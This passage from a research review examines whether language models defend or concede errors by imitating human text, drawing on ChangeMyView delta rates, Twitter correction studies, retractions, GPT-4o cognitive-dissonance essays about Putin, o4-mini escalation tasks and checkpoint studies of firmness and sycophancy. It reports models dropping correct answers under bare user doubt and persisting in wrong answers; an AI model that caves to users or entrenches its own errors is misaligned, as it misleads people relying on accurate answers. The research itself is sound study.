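Text can also overstate how often people defend their errors, because those who change their minds often say nothing. Suppose 100 people make a false claim online and someone corrects each of them. Sixty accept the correction but don't reply, 10 write that they were wrong, and 30 defend the claim. Seventy people changed their minds, but 30 of the 40 replies defend the claim, so a model that learned from those replies would usually defend it.

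## How often people admit error in writing

The relevant figure for the imitation account is the share of replies to an objection in which the writer concedes. Most studies use measures that also count people who never replied, such as the share of errors that anyone corrects.

### A forum for changing one's mind

Some of the best counts come from r/ChangeMyView, a discussion group on Reddit. A user posts an opinion with reasons for it, and others argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster replies with a delta (Δ) and explains what changed.

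*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) studied more than 18,000 discussions from the first years of Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. In about 70% of the discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the original poster, the poster awarded no delta, the forum's mark for a reply that changed their view.

*The language of opinion change on social media* (Monti, Aiello and colleagues, 2022) counted deltas in discussions of politics and society. Of 46,046 posts, 20,239 (44%) had at least one comment that earned a delta, but of the 3,690,687 comments on those posts, only 38,165 (1.0%) earned one.

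Each poster in the first figure had many chances to concede, and the second figure includes comments that nobody expected the poster to answer, so neither is the rate at which posters concede when they reply. The same data allow a rough estimate of that rate. Each post had about 80 comments and 0.83 deltas on average. If posters wrote a tenth of the comments, which is a guess, about 10% of their replies awarded a delta; if they wrote a fifth, about 5% did.

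The chance of a delta also varied with the length of the dispute. Tan and colleagues found that a little back-and-forth was associated with a higher chance, but when a challenger had replied five times, the success rate was about 1 in 3,000. None of the 129 exchanges with six or more replies from the challenger produced a delta. Posters who are easy to persuade may concede early and leave mostly stubborn ones in the long exchanges, so this doesn't show that arguing makes people more stubborn. A model that learned from these discussions would still become less likely to concede as a dispute went on.

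These rates are probably higher than in ordinary arguments, because the forum is for people who accept that they may be wrong or want help changing their view. Moderators require posters to engage with their challengers. The forum also keeps a leaderboard of users who have earned deltas, which gives challengers a reason to argue well.

The forum gives an upper bound only for opinions. One poster argued that people should be allowed to drive at whatever speed they like, and no single fact can settle that. People may admit to a wrong date more readily than to a wrong political view, so the rate for plain factual errors could be higher. A delta may also mark less than a full reversal. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes full reversals from revised views and from admissions that a challenger has made a good point, and it warns that deltas almost certainly miss smaller shifts.

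### After a correction on social media

On ordinary social media, most people do nothing visible after a correction. *Rumor Response, Debunking Response, and Decision Makings of Misinformed Twitter Users* (Wang and Zhuang, 2018) examined what users did after spreading a rumour and then seeing it debunked. It covered two rumours from Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and two from the Boston Marathon bombings in 2013. Depending on the rumour, 3% to 10% of users deleted their tweet, 0% to 20% posted a clarification, and 78% to 97% did neither. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* cites an observational study in which Twitter users ignored 73% of the corrections they received from other users.

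Some people who didn't respond to a correction probably missed it or had lost interest by the time it came, so failing to respond isn't the same as defending a claim.

Deleting a post removes an error without admitting it. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write "community notes" that appear under misleading posts if other users rate the notes as helpful enough. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) compared posts on either side of this threshold and found that the odds that a post had disappeared were about twice as high if its note had been displayed. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no clear drop in the misleading posts that users wrote after being corrected.

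When people argue about a correction, a few of them may write much of the text. In *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?*, a doctoral thesis on Twitter and Facebook users, Berriche (2024) found that corrections and disagreements rarely led to real debate and more often led to "dialogues of the deaf" among a small number of very active users.

The American Press Institute's *How false information spreads and gets corrected on Twitter* reports that 43% of users who had come across a false tweet said they learned of the error from a later tweet by the same source. This is a share of users, not of errors, so it could make self-correction look more common than it is. A single correction from a news organisation with a million followers could account for many of those users.

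### Corrections in science and newspapers

Retraction is the most formal way for scientists to admit an error in a paper, and it is rare. *Nature* reported in December 2023 that journals had retracted just over 0.2% of the papers published in 2022. That figure doesn't measure how often scientists admit their mistakes, because it counts all papers, including those with no serious error. Many retractions also aren't admissions. The most common reason for them is misconduct, as Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) point out in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, and a journal can retract a paper against its authors' wishes.

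Rohrer's team ran the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to describe findings they had published but no longer believed because of their own mistakes. The team received 13 statements. In one, Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine describe how a colleague who wanted to use their data for a workshop questioned their statistical model. They looked into it for a couple of days, agreed that their main result no longer held, and asked the journal to retract the paper.

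The project also included an anonymous survey of 316 scientists, who weren't a representative sample. Forty-four percent said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Only 17% of the cases they described, or about 24 scientists, were on the public record. Most of these disclosures appeared in later papers, conference talks or social media posts that had no direct link to the original article.

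Among survey respondents who hadn't made their doubts about a finding public, 68% said they weren't sure enough, 46% thought going public was unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention, and 24% worried about how others would see it. The survey mostly measures whether people volunteer an admission, because it didn't require that anyone had challenged the finding.

Newspaper corrections more closely resemble a dispute, because the people quoted in a story can complain about it. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, sent questionnaires to major sources for 3,600 articles. About 70% of the sources replied, and they reported 2,615 factual errors, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error*. Maier then followed 1,220 stories that sources had identified as flawed. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, he says newspapers corrected 23 of them,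 or 1.9%.

That figure could be low because only about one source in ten told the newspaper about the errors they saw. But even for the 130 sources who asked for a correction, newspapers published only four (3%). Editors may have thought that some of these errors were trivial, or that the source was mistaken.

### What silence does to the record

In most of these settings, people who didn't admit an error seem to have written little or nothing more about it.

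| Setting | Counted out of | Admitted or corrected | What the others did |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChangeMyView (Tan and colleagues) | Active discussions | About 30% | Replied at least once without awarding a delta |
| Twitter rumours (Wang and Zhuang) | Users who spread a rumour and were then debunked | 0–20% posted a clarification | Mostly left the tweet up without clarifying it |
| Science (Rohrer and colleagues) | Cases in which a scientist lost confidence in a finding | 17% | Kept their doubts off the public record |
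| Newspapers (Nieman Reports) | Stories that a source called flawed | 1.9% | Published no correction |
| Newspapers (The Wilson Quarterly) | Sources who asked for a correction | 3% | Published no correction |

A low rate of admission among all corrected users is therefore compatible with a high rate among those who reply. Suppose 20% of the users corrected about a rumour posted a clarification. If none of the others defended their tweet, every reply would be an admission, and a model trained on those replies would always concede. If another 60% defended it, a quarter of the replies would be admissions. Wang and Zhuang's categories don't separate people who defended a rumour from those who said nothing. The difference matters because a chat model, unlike a person, has to respond to every objection, so it would draw on the people who replied.

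People who keep arguing also write more replies. In the earlier example, 40 people reply to a correction, 10 conceding and 30 defending the claim. If those who concede write one reply each and the defenders write four each, only 10 of the 130 replies, or about 8%, are concessions.

A model that copied these exchanges would still concede 25% of the time after the first objection, rather than 8%, because it takes into account how far the dispute has gone and 10 of the 40 replies at that point concede. The extra defences affect only what it writes after the second, third and fourth objections. The length of a defence matters even less, because a long one contains more tokens but is still only one example of how someone responded. People who keep arguing should therefore make a model concede less mainly in long disputes, which is also when posters on r/ChangeMyView stopped awarding deltas.

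### Admissions in pretraining text

Researchers could count admissions of error in pretraining corpora, which would measure more directly what a model learns from. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, did something similar for habits of reasoning. They used a language model to classify 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical text. They looked for verification, where the writer checks an intermediate result, and backtracking, where the writer explicitly drops an approach that isn't working.

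Both habits were infrequent, even though the collections were built for mathematical reasoning. One likely reason is that people usually publish the finished solution and leave out their false starts. Backtracking is still easier than conceding to someone else, because a writer who notes that an approach won't work is correcting a step nobody has challenged and has no reputation to protect.

Models pick up some of this habit from pretraining. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that a pretrained model reflected on its own work in about 0.6% of cases on a set of mathematics problems. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), explicit reflection was rare in partly trained OLMo 2 models but became more common with further pretraining. Gandhi and colleagues found much more backtracking and verification in a small Qwen base model than in a Llama base model of similar size, so a single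 figure for human text wouldn't predict how often every base model reflects on its work.

No one seems to have published counts of admissions such as "I was wrong" or "I stand corrected" in a pretraining corpus, though the tools to count them exist. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) searched two large corpora for phrases typical of chatbots. "As an AI language model" never occurred in the Pile, which predates ChatGPT, and occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer corpus. In a set of SFT conversations, it occurred about 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion. SFT data may still contain few corrections, since *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a median of zero correction markers in several common SFT sets without long reasoning.

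A search for "I was wrong" would be hard to interpret because the phrase also appears in song lyrics, memoirs, and sentences like "I thought I was wrong, but I wasn't". It would also miss people who concede by writing "good catch" or "fixed, thanks". A better method would be to sample objections to both true and false claims and classify the reply to each.

If pretraining text contains very few assistants, as the chatbot counts suggest, a base model has few examples of an assistant answering an objection and has to draw on other kinds of writers.

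### Which writers the assistant resembles

*Story Imprinting* suggests that the assistant takes more after helpful experts than after forum posters. If so, how often experts admit error matters most. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, is a good place to look for such experts, because other users can comment on an answer and its author can edit it. According to *RAG-Reflect* (2026), a study by Soni and Nadi found that only about 5% of comments on answers led to an edit. *Towards Better Answers* (2024) instead measures the share of answers that anyone edited after a comment, and reports 4.6%. Both figures include comments that don't point out a real error.

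Many comments don't point out errors. *SOTorrent* (2018) examined 50 posts in which a comment and an edit came within ten minutes of each other. The comment and the edit were clearly related in 34 of the 50 posts, and comments asked for more information in 22 of the 50.

Experts who accept a correction can edit it into their answer without writing that they were wrong. If the comment that prompted the edit stays up, the page shows someone objecting to an answer that is now correct. The final version doesn't show that the expert conceded by changing the text, so a model trained on it might even learn that objections to experts are usually mistaken.

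When a reference work such as an encyclopedia corrects a false sentence, the new version usually contains neither the error nor the objection to it. A model trained on that version can learn how to state facts, but not how to respond to someone who disputes them.

Nobody seems to have measured how often experts concede when they reply to a valid objection, which is the most relevant number here. Researchers could estimate it from Stack Overflow's edit histories. They would need to find answers where someone correctly pointed out an error, then count how many authors fixed it silently, admitted it in a comment, argued or did nothing.

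We can't infer much about how an assistant should behave from a low rate of admission in online arguments unless we know how much weight the model gives to that way of replying. Suppose that experts concede in 60% of their replies to valid objections and people in forum quarrels in 10% (both invented figures). A model that gives a weight of 90% to the experts' way of replying and the rest to the forum's would concede 55% of the time. At a weight of 30% for the experts, it would concede 25% of the time.

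One experiment also compared people and models on the same task, though not in natural disputes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, told persuaders to argue for an assigned answer, sometimes a false one, to a reasoning question. Human persuaders gave up their assigned position in 39 of 614 conversations (6.4%), and in 41% of those they did so in their first message. GPT-5 never gave up its position in 702 conversations. In earlier experiments, GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it argued for a false answer to the same questions.

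Human habits are unlikely to have changed enough between the two models to explain that difference. Jones and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may follow instructions more strictly. How often people conceded was therefore a poor predictor of what GPT-5 would do in this task.

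## Whether models show the conditions that matter in human studies

If models copy human commitment, the conditions that strengthen it in people should strengthen it in models too. These conditions include free choice, which is central to dissonance theory, and responsibility for the original decision, which is central to research on escalation. Researchers can easily build either condition into a prompt. Sensitivity to these conditions would be better evidence of imitation than stubbornness alone, which could have many causes. Apart from imitation, there is no obvious reason for a model to treat a task it chose differently from one that a user assigned.

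### Essays for and against Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) gave the induced-compliance task to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The team included Eddie Harmon-Jones, one of the psychologists who disputed the large replication that tested students.

In the first study, the researchers told GPT-4o that they were preparing materials for an experiment and wanted an essay presenting Vladimir Putin as either a good or a bad leader. They said it could "freely choose" which to write, but that they already had several essays of one kind and needed more of the other. In a control condition, they asked for an essay about the normal distribution. They then said the next task was unrelated, told the model not to base its answers on the essay, and asked it to rate Putin from 1 to 7 in four respects. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation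 so that no rating could influence another.

Across 150 conversations, GPT-4o rated Putin higher after writing an essay praising him and lower after writing one criticising him. Its average rating of his overall leadership was 4.7 after the positive essay, 3.2 after the critical one and 3.9 after an essay on statistics. For the four ratings combined, the difference between the positive and critical essays was d = 3.8.

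The second study, with 900 conversations, added a version without choice, in which the prompt required GPT-4o to write a particular essay and ended with a sentence beginning "I insist". The gap was d = 3.2 without choice and d = 4.2 with it. To check whether choice had its effect simply by producing better essays, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for clarity, tone and how satisfying a sympathetic reader would find them. Adjusting for these ratings barely reduced the effect of choice.

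The differences in points on the seven-point scale are easier to interpret.

| Question about Putin | Gap between essays, no choice | Gap between essays, choice |
|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 0.98 | 1.46 |
| Effect on Russia | 1.53 | 2.08 |
| Economic effectiveness | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| Vision | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The gap averaged about 1.0 point when GPT-4o had no choice and 1.4 points when it did, so roughly three-quarters of the effect appeared without choice. Dissonance theory predicts little change in that condition. Lehr's team accepts that some of the effect may come simply from having a favourable or hostile essay in the conversation, and bases its argument on the increase when the model had a choice.

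### Why the effects look so large

GPT-4o's scores varied little, which helps explain why its d of 4 is far larger than the effects found in research on people, since d divides a difference by the spread of individual scores. Holding 150 conversations with one model is more like asking the same person 150 times than asking 150 students with different views on tuition fees.

In one of the team's pilot studies, the gap in ratings between the essays was 2.4 points without choice and 2.9 points with it, an increase of about a fifth. But the effect size, d, more than tripled, from 5.9 to 18.8, mainly because the ratings of each essay were almost identical in the choice condition.

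The contrast with people is much smaller when measured as a share of the rating scale. A freely chosen essay in praise of Putin raised GPT-4o's four ratings by an average of 0.8 points over the control essay, which is 13% of the distance from 1 to 7. In the 39-laboratory replication by Vaidis and colleagues, a freely chosen essay moved students' ratings by about 6% of the distance from 1 to 9. By this measure, GPT-4o's ratings moved about twice as far as the students', whereas its d was about ten times theirs (2.7 compared with 0.26). Even the twofold difference is only a rough guide, because the topics and questions also differed.

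The replication also complicates the comparison, because GPT-4o was sensitive to a condition that may not affect people much. Lehr and colleagues describe the human effect as well replicated, but in the replication, feeling free to refuse made no difference to the students' attitudes.

### What the choice wording might do

The choice effect depended on the question and the wording. It was unclear or absent in three of the 12 pilots the team ran before the main studies, including both that asked about Putin's leadership style. The researchers adjusted their prompts along the way and settled on asking for GPT-4o's "true perceptions" partly because choice had a clearer effect with that wording. They registered their plan for the 900 conversations in advance, so the main result is unlikely to be due to chance, but it applies to a prompt they had selected partly for showing the effect.

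In the last pilot, the researchers used OpenAI's API instead of the ChatGPT website. After some of the essays, they asked GPT-4o whether it had chosen freely, and it often said that it hadn't, even in the choice condition. Choice still widened the gap between essays by about as much as in conversations without this question. If the effect came from the model treating the essay as its own free act, these denials should have weakened the effect. The pilot had only about 20 conversations per condition, so this is only weak evidence.

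Choice could also matter without dissonance. Suppose half of all writers admire Putin, and that when free to choose, 80% of his admirers and 20% of his critics write in his favour (invented figures). A favourable essay then raises the chance that its writer is an admirer from 50% to 80%. If everyone has to write in his favour, the chance stays at 50%. A model that predicts a rating from the preceding text could therefore rate Putin higher after a freely chosen favourable essay than after a required one, because what people choose to write usually reflects their opinions.

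Lehr's team argues that an effect of context alone would be the same with or without choice. But the instructions are part of the context too, so changing them could change the effect. According to self-perception theory, people infer their own attitudes from what they do. A model could infer anyone's attitudes in the same way. To check this, researchers could show GPT-4o the instructions and the finished essay, say that a stranger wrote it, and ask how the stranger would rate Putin. If choice changed these predictions as much as it changed the model's own ratings, there would be no need to suppose that the model has anything like a self.

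### The dispute over who wrote the essay

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, tested whether GPT-4o had to write the essay itself for its ratings to change. They repeated the first study three times, each time comparing essays the model wrote with essays the user supplied. One version used the ChatGPT website and another used the API. In the third, they put the whole exchange into a single block of text and labelled it as the work of either the user or the model. GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the essay's position in every condition, whoever had written it.

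Cummins and colleagues also object to treating "context" and "selfhood" as rival explanations. Everything a model writes depends on the text in its context, so they think the useful question is why this particular text had this effect. They note that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's answers, and that nobody explains those changes by saying that the model has a self.

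The experiments by Cummins and colleagues weaken the first study considerably. The effect also appears when someone else supplies the essay, so the model can't need to write the essay itself for the effect to occur. The experiments don't settle the second study's finding, because they didn't repeat the condition without choice. The effect could also appear in both authorship conditions but be stronger in one, as Khullar and colleagues found when models rated computer code.

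*Reply to Cummins et al* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) rejects the charge of anthropomorphism, noting that the original paper described GPT-4o as mimicking dissonance and denied that the results indicate sentience. It also presents new data that it says invalidate the critique's evidence. To favor an explanation based on selfhood over the alternatives, however, the data would have to show that choice matters more when GPT-4o wrote the essay than when a user supplied an identical one. Showing that authorship has some effect wouldn't be enough, because a label identifying the author is also part of the context.

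Part of the disagreement is about words. Lehr and colleagues used "cognitive consistency" in the preprint's title and changed it to "cognitive dissonance" in the published version. Dissonance is a theory about why people show the kind of consistency that GPT-4o showed.

Inconsistency alone does not show dissonance. Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, gave several models a test of cognitive dissonance and found that the models contradicted themselves. But a model can contradict itself simply because different prompts produce different answers, without changing any belief to remove the conflict.

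### Money for a failing division

The closest test of responsibility gave the opposite of the human result. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted Staw's investment task for o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The model made the first investment itself in half of the 2,000 runs and inherited a predecessor's in the rest. The table shows how much of the second investment of $20 million went to the division that received the first.

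| Original decision and result | Business students (Staw) | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice, division failed | $13.1m | $4.65m |
| Someone else's choice, division failed | $9.4m | $5.18m |
| Own choice, division succeeded | $9.2m | $14.41m |
| Someone else's choice, division succeeded | $8.4m | $14.19m |

Unlike Staw's students, o4-mini gave the least money to a failing division it had chosen itself. In the 500 runs where its own choice had failed, it never gave that division more than $8 million, so most of the money always went elsewhere.

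The half-million-dollar difference between o4-mini's own failures and a predecessor's is less well supported. Only the prompts in which o4-mini had made the first choice added that senior managers were watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgment. This was meant to increase its sense of responsibility, but it may just have made the model more cautious about a failing division. The experiment provides no evidence that responsibility makes o4-mini stick with a bad decision, and it is unclear whether responsibility makes the model more willing to drop one.

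In a further 2,000 runs, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the original choice. It did not support a plan to put more money into a failing division in any of 500 runs. But it supported a plan to put more into a successful division only 5.6% of the time, so it may have opposed the vice-president's plans to reinvest regardless of the division's results.

### Two agents and a character with a lot to lose

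o4-mini behaved very differently when Barkett and colleagues had two copies of it discuss a failing investment. After three rounds of messages, pairs of equals escalated in 99.2% of runs. When one copy played the vice-president and the other an adviser, they escalated in 46.2%.

If this is right, discussion between models could entrench a mistake that a single model would correct. But in all 500 discussions, the agents were responsible for a choice that had failed. The study didn't test agents who had inherited the choice, or a division that had succeeded, so we can't tell whether responsibility mattered, or even whether failure did. Two agents of equal standing might have concentrated the money in one division whatever its history.

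The paper's figures also conflict. It gives the average share of the money going to the consumer division as 0.462 for pairs with a vice-president and 0.992 for equals, the same digits as the escalation rates. Given the group sizes, the overall average should be 0.728, but the paper reports 0.487. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, so the 99.2% escalation rate for equals deserves little weight until someone repeats the experiment.

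In the last study, the prompt cast o4-mini as a finance executive with strong reasons to persist. The executive had championed one division for more than 20 years while its results declined, and held stock options that depended on it. The executive was also going through a divorce, had a child's university fees to pay, and was worried about losing job and reputation. Over 2,000 runs, o4-mini gave the failing division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

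There was no neutral version of this prompt for comparison, and o4-mini hadn't made an earlier decision that it could be committed to. The stock options alone could explain the result, because an executive who owns them may gain from propping up the division even if the company loses. The 2,000 runs also contain less information than a reader might expect because, given the quartiles in the paper, at least half of the answers must have been exactly 64.61% or 83.60%.

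This last result is better evidence of role play than of commitment. A model that continues a story about a cornered executive will probably write what a cornered executive would do, as Shanahan and colleagues' account of role play predicts. The imitation account also requires the ordinary assistant to behave this way without a prompt that gives it a career to protect, and o4-mini didn't do so in the basic task.

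These results all come from one model. A fairer test of personal stakes would use several models and change one detail at a time, for example by tying the stock options to the successful division or removing them. It would also let the model itself choose the division before learning that the division had failed.

### Decisions that a prompt attributes to the model

An older benchmark, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), covers many more models, 20 in all, but tests responsibility less directly. It has 1,000 test cases for each of 30 biases. Its escalation test describes a past business decision and evidence that it was a mistake, then measures how strongly the model intends to change the decision. One version attributes the decision to the model and the other to someone else.

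The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. If a model's intention to change the decision is 50% when a colleague made it and 40% when the model supposedly did, the score is 0.2. A score of 0 means responsibility made no difference. GPT-4o averaged 0.12, a slight tendency in the same direction as people. The paper lists the 30 biases roughly from the most humanlike results to those opposite to the human pattern, and escalation is 21st.

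People tend to prefer whatever option is already in place, and investors tend to keep losing shares for too long. On average, the 20 models showed a strong tendency toward change in both of these related cases. This is more consistent with o4-mini's readiness to abandon a failing division than with a general human habit of sticking with past decisions.

Two other tests of GPT-4o are closer to the situation of a user who objects. In one, Malberg and colleagues gave the model a proposal and several arguments against it, and asked how many of the arguments were relevant, either before or after it had supposedly made up its mind. GPT-4o scored 0.00, so having already decided made no difference on average. In the other, they told the model that it had succeeded or failed at a task and asked how far its own qualities explained the result. GPT-4o scored 0.59, which means it took credit for success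 much more readily than blame for failure. It therefore made excuses much as people do, but showed little tendency to dismiss objections or persist with a mistake.

The model had not made the decision or done the task in any of these tests; it was only told that it was responsible. Such tests could miss most of the effect of responsibility if responsibility works like authorship in Khullar and colleagues' experiments, where merely telling a model that it had written some code made little difference.

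No one seems to have published a test of free choice or responsibility on the leading models of 2026. The closest comparison between generations is *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026), which had people, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judge a defendant's guilt from the same evidence in different orders. All three gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating evidence came last, but the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. If newer models are generally less swayed by what they have just processed, an essay about Putin should also move them less. But the legal task didn't involve choice or commitment, so it doesn't show whether newer models share GPT-4o's sensitivity to those.

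### Whether models reproduce the textbook

GPT-4o may have responded to having a choice because textbooks say that people do. A model trained on decades of such descriptions could reproduce the result whether or not people behave that way. The prompts made this easy because, much like the instructions in human experiments, they mentioned a future study, invited the model to choose freely, and said that the researchers already had enough essays of the other kind.

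The best evidence for this idea is the direction of the choice effect, since GPT-4o's ratings matched the textbook account on a point where the results from thousands of students did not. The size of the effect is poor evidence, because most of its difference from the human effect comes from how little GPT-4o's ratings varied. The textbook account also predicts little change without choice, but GPT-4o's ratings changed a good deal in that condition. Perhaps an ordinary effect of context produced most of the change and learned descriptions of dissonance added the rest, but that doesn't explain why choice had almost no effect on the ratings of Putin's vision.

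o4-mini's results on the investment task are harder to reconcile with textbook imitation. The prompts kept Staw's two divisions and dated the decisions to 1967 and 1972, so the model had plenty of clues to a famous experiment, and it did the opposite of what Staw's students did. A defender of the idea could reply that business textbooks also tell managers to ignore money they have already spent, and that o4-mini followed this advice instead of copying the finding. That is plausible, especially for a model that reasons before answering. But if the idea allows a model either to copy a textbook finding or to follow the textbook's advice, it can explain almost any result. Its supporters would have to say beforehand which they expect.

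If GPT-4o responds to choice only when a prompt resembles a textbook psychology experiment, the Putin studies provide very little evidence about how it would treat its own errors in ordinary conversation, such as an argument about Mercury's moons.

### How to test it

One approach is to disguise the experiment. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (2026) compared models' answers to recognisable and disguised health questionnaires. On a questionnaire about drinking, OpenAI's o1 models scored in the hazardous range when the questionnaire was disguised and lower when it was recognisable. GPT-4o models' scores changed little on that questionnaire but a lot on those about mental health. Recognising a questionnaire can therefore change a model's answers, and the direction and size of the change vary between models.

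A disguised version of the Putin study would keep its structure and drop everything that suggests psychology. A user might ask a model to argue for one of two database designs. In one condition, the user would mention needing arguments for a particular design but leave the choice to the model. In the other, the user would require arguments for that design. Much later in the conversation, the user would ask which design is better. People would do the same task. If choice affected the model only in the familiar version, that would support textbook imitation. If choice affected the model in both versions and people in neither, imitation of textbooks and of ordinary behaviour would both look unlikely, and inference from choices to opinions would be a better explanation.

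Researchers could also train models on invented textbook chapters, using the method of Højmark and colleagues. They would train one copy of a model on chapters saying that free choice makes people change their attitudes less, and another on chapters with the usual finding, that it makes them change more. If the two copies then responded to choice in opposite ways, descriptions of human behaviour would be enough to produce the effect. To show that such descriptions had produced it in GPT-4o, researchers would still need to search the training data or test a model trained without them.

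These experiments would not measure persistence in error directly, because nobody in them objects to a false claim. In a direct test, a model could choose one of two false answers to a question, or be assigned one, and then argue for it. A user would object with the correct fact, and the researchers would count concessions. A model might defend a chosen answer more than an assigned one just because it found that answer more plausible from the start, the same problem that Chen and Risen found in the human studies of choice. The assigned answers should therefore be ones that the model picked in other runs, so that the only remaining difference is whether it made the choice in this conversation.

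## At which stage of training the behaviour appears

The most direct way to find out where a behaviour comes from is to compare checkpoints of one model, because they differ only in the training between them. Finished models from different companies also differ in pretraining data, size, example conversations and rewards. Checkpoint comparisons are still better at showing when a behaviour appeared than what produced it. Most of the models in this research are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

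### Firmness and push

Yao and colleagues measured firmness and push on multiple-choice questions. Let p(a) be the probability that a model gives to its preferred answer and p(x) the probability it gives to a rival, before anyone suggests anything. The model's firmness, or lead, is:

firmness = ln p(a) − ln p(x)

The researchers then add a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", where B is the rival, and read the new probabilities, p′(a) and p′(x). The push is the resulting loss of lead:

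push = [ln p(a) − ln p(x)] − [ln p′(a) − ln p′(x)]

The model flips when the rival answer becomes its top answer, which can happen only if the push is at least as large as the firmness.

Suppose a base model has a lead of 1, so it favours its answer by about 2.7 to 1. A user's suggestion with a push of 1.5 lowers the lead to −0.5, and the model now favours the user's answer by about 1.6 to 1. After post-training, the model has a lead of 5, or about 148 to 1, and the same suggestion has a push of 3. This lowers the lead to 2, so the model still favours its first answer by about 7 to 1. Someone who counted only changed answers would conclude that post-training had made the model harder to influence, although the suggestion's push doubled.

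This looks like healthy resistance to a bad suggestion if the model's first answer was right, but if the user was right, the same results would mean that the base model corrects its error and the chat model persists in it.

### How post-training changes firmness

Yao and colleagues measured 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each made up of a base model and the models trained from it: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute built on the Llama 3.1 base model. Post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large, depending on the lineage and the question set.

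Accuracy rose much less. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, OLMo 2 went from 56% to 57% and Llama 3.1 from 64% to 67%, while Qwen2.5 and Mistral didn't improve. TruthfulQA was the exception, with gains of up to 17 percentage points. On MMLU, the finished models typically gave their preferred answer a probability of at least 89% but got only 57% to 71% of the questions right.

In OLMo 2, the lead grew at every stage of post-training. In Tülu 3, it grew during SFT and DPO, then stayed the same during outcome training. The growth therefore begins during SFT, when the model is only imitating example conversations and no one has yet scored its replies. Model size doesn't explain the growth, since a Llama base model with 70 billion parameters was less firm than the chat model with 8 billion.

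*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, by De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), compared 56 models and checkpoints from six families. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, instruction tuning mainly made models firmer in their answers and did little to reduce the effect of a suggestion on them.

Yao and colleagues argue that these larger leads protect wrong answers from correction just as they protect right answers from bad suggestions. The arithmetic supports this, but they didn't measure it. Their main results cover only questions that the model got right before someone suggested a wrong answer. A model's lead may be smaller when it is wrong, which would weaken the protection. Their design already includes questions that the model got wrong, paired with a suggestion of the right answer, so the same method could test this.

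### Whether base models give way

Base models already treat a claim in the prompt as evidence. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, a professor's statement generally influenced the model more than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The team made ten such comparisons on four sets of questions in each lineage, and the base model and the post-trained model built from it agreed on which claim had more influence in 196 of 200 cases. The differences were small in the base models, where just mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had at least half the influence of the professor's statement. Much of the effect therefore comes simply from words appearing in the context, though who said them also matters somewhat.

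Yao and colleagues also tested how models respond to an objection after they have answered. The objection was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and names no other answer. They could measure the effect in only three base models, because OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter. Those three dropped at most 20% of their correct answers at nearly every level of firmness, and almost none of their firmest ones. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped more than its base model did at the same firmness. The finished models dropped more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Yao and colleagues conclude that this kind of capitulation comes from post-training. In Tülu 3 it was already present after SFT.

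Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, report what looks like the opposite. They tested Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 (a small open model from Hugging Face) on mathematical and medical questions. The base models abandoned correct answers in 59% to 78% of exchanges, compared with 51% to 61% after SFT. The team also measured agreement with users' opinions and flattering advice, and both rose during SFT in most cases. In all nine combinations of model and test, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the score after preference training.

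These results conflict mostly because the protocols differ. Yang and colleagues proposed an answer in every objection, and in three-quarters of the objections they added a claim of expertise, an invented explanation or an invented citation. They placed half of the objections before the question, in a fresh conversation where the model had no earlier answer to give up. Those conversations test whether a model defers to a claim in the prompt, and Yao and colleagues found that base models also do this.

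The two teams tested one base model in common, Llama 3.1 8B, so their results for it can be compared more closely. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, the model switched on about half of the questions when the user named a different answer, close to the 59% that Yang and colleagues report. When the user only expressed doubt, it dropped at most a fifth of its correct answers.

Other details probably also raised the base models' figures. In the exchanges where the objection came after an answer, Yang and colleagues ended the base model's prompt with the words "Revised Answer:". A model that predicts text will tend to continue this with a revision. They also let models write long answers, which GPT-5.4 mini then marked as correct or incorrect. A weak model may reach a different result each time it works through a problem, even when no one objects, and the protocol had no neutral follow-up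 to measure how often this happened.

Some of the disagreement remains, because base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned answers about half the time under a bare challenge in a study by Genadi and others, which Yao and colleagues cite. The three larger base models may therefore have been stable because of their size or because of how the researchers presented the conversation.

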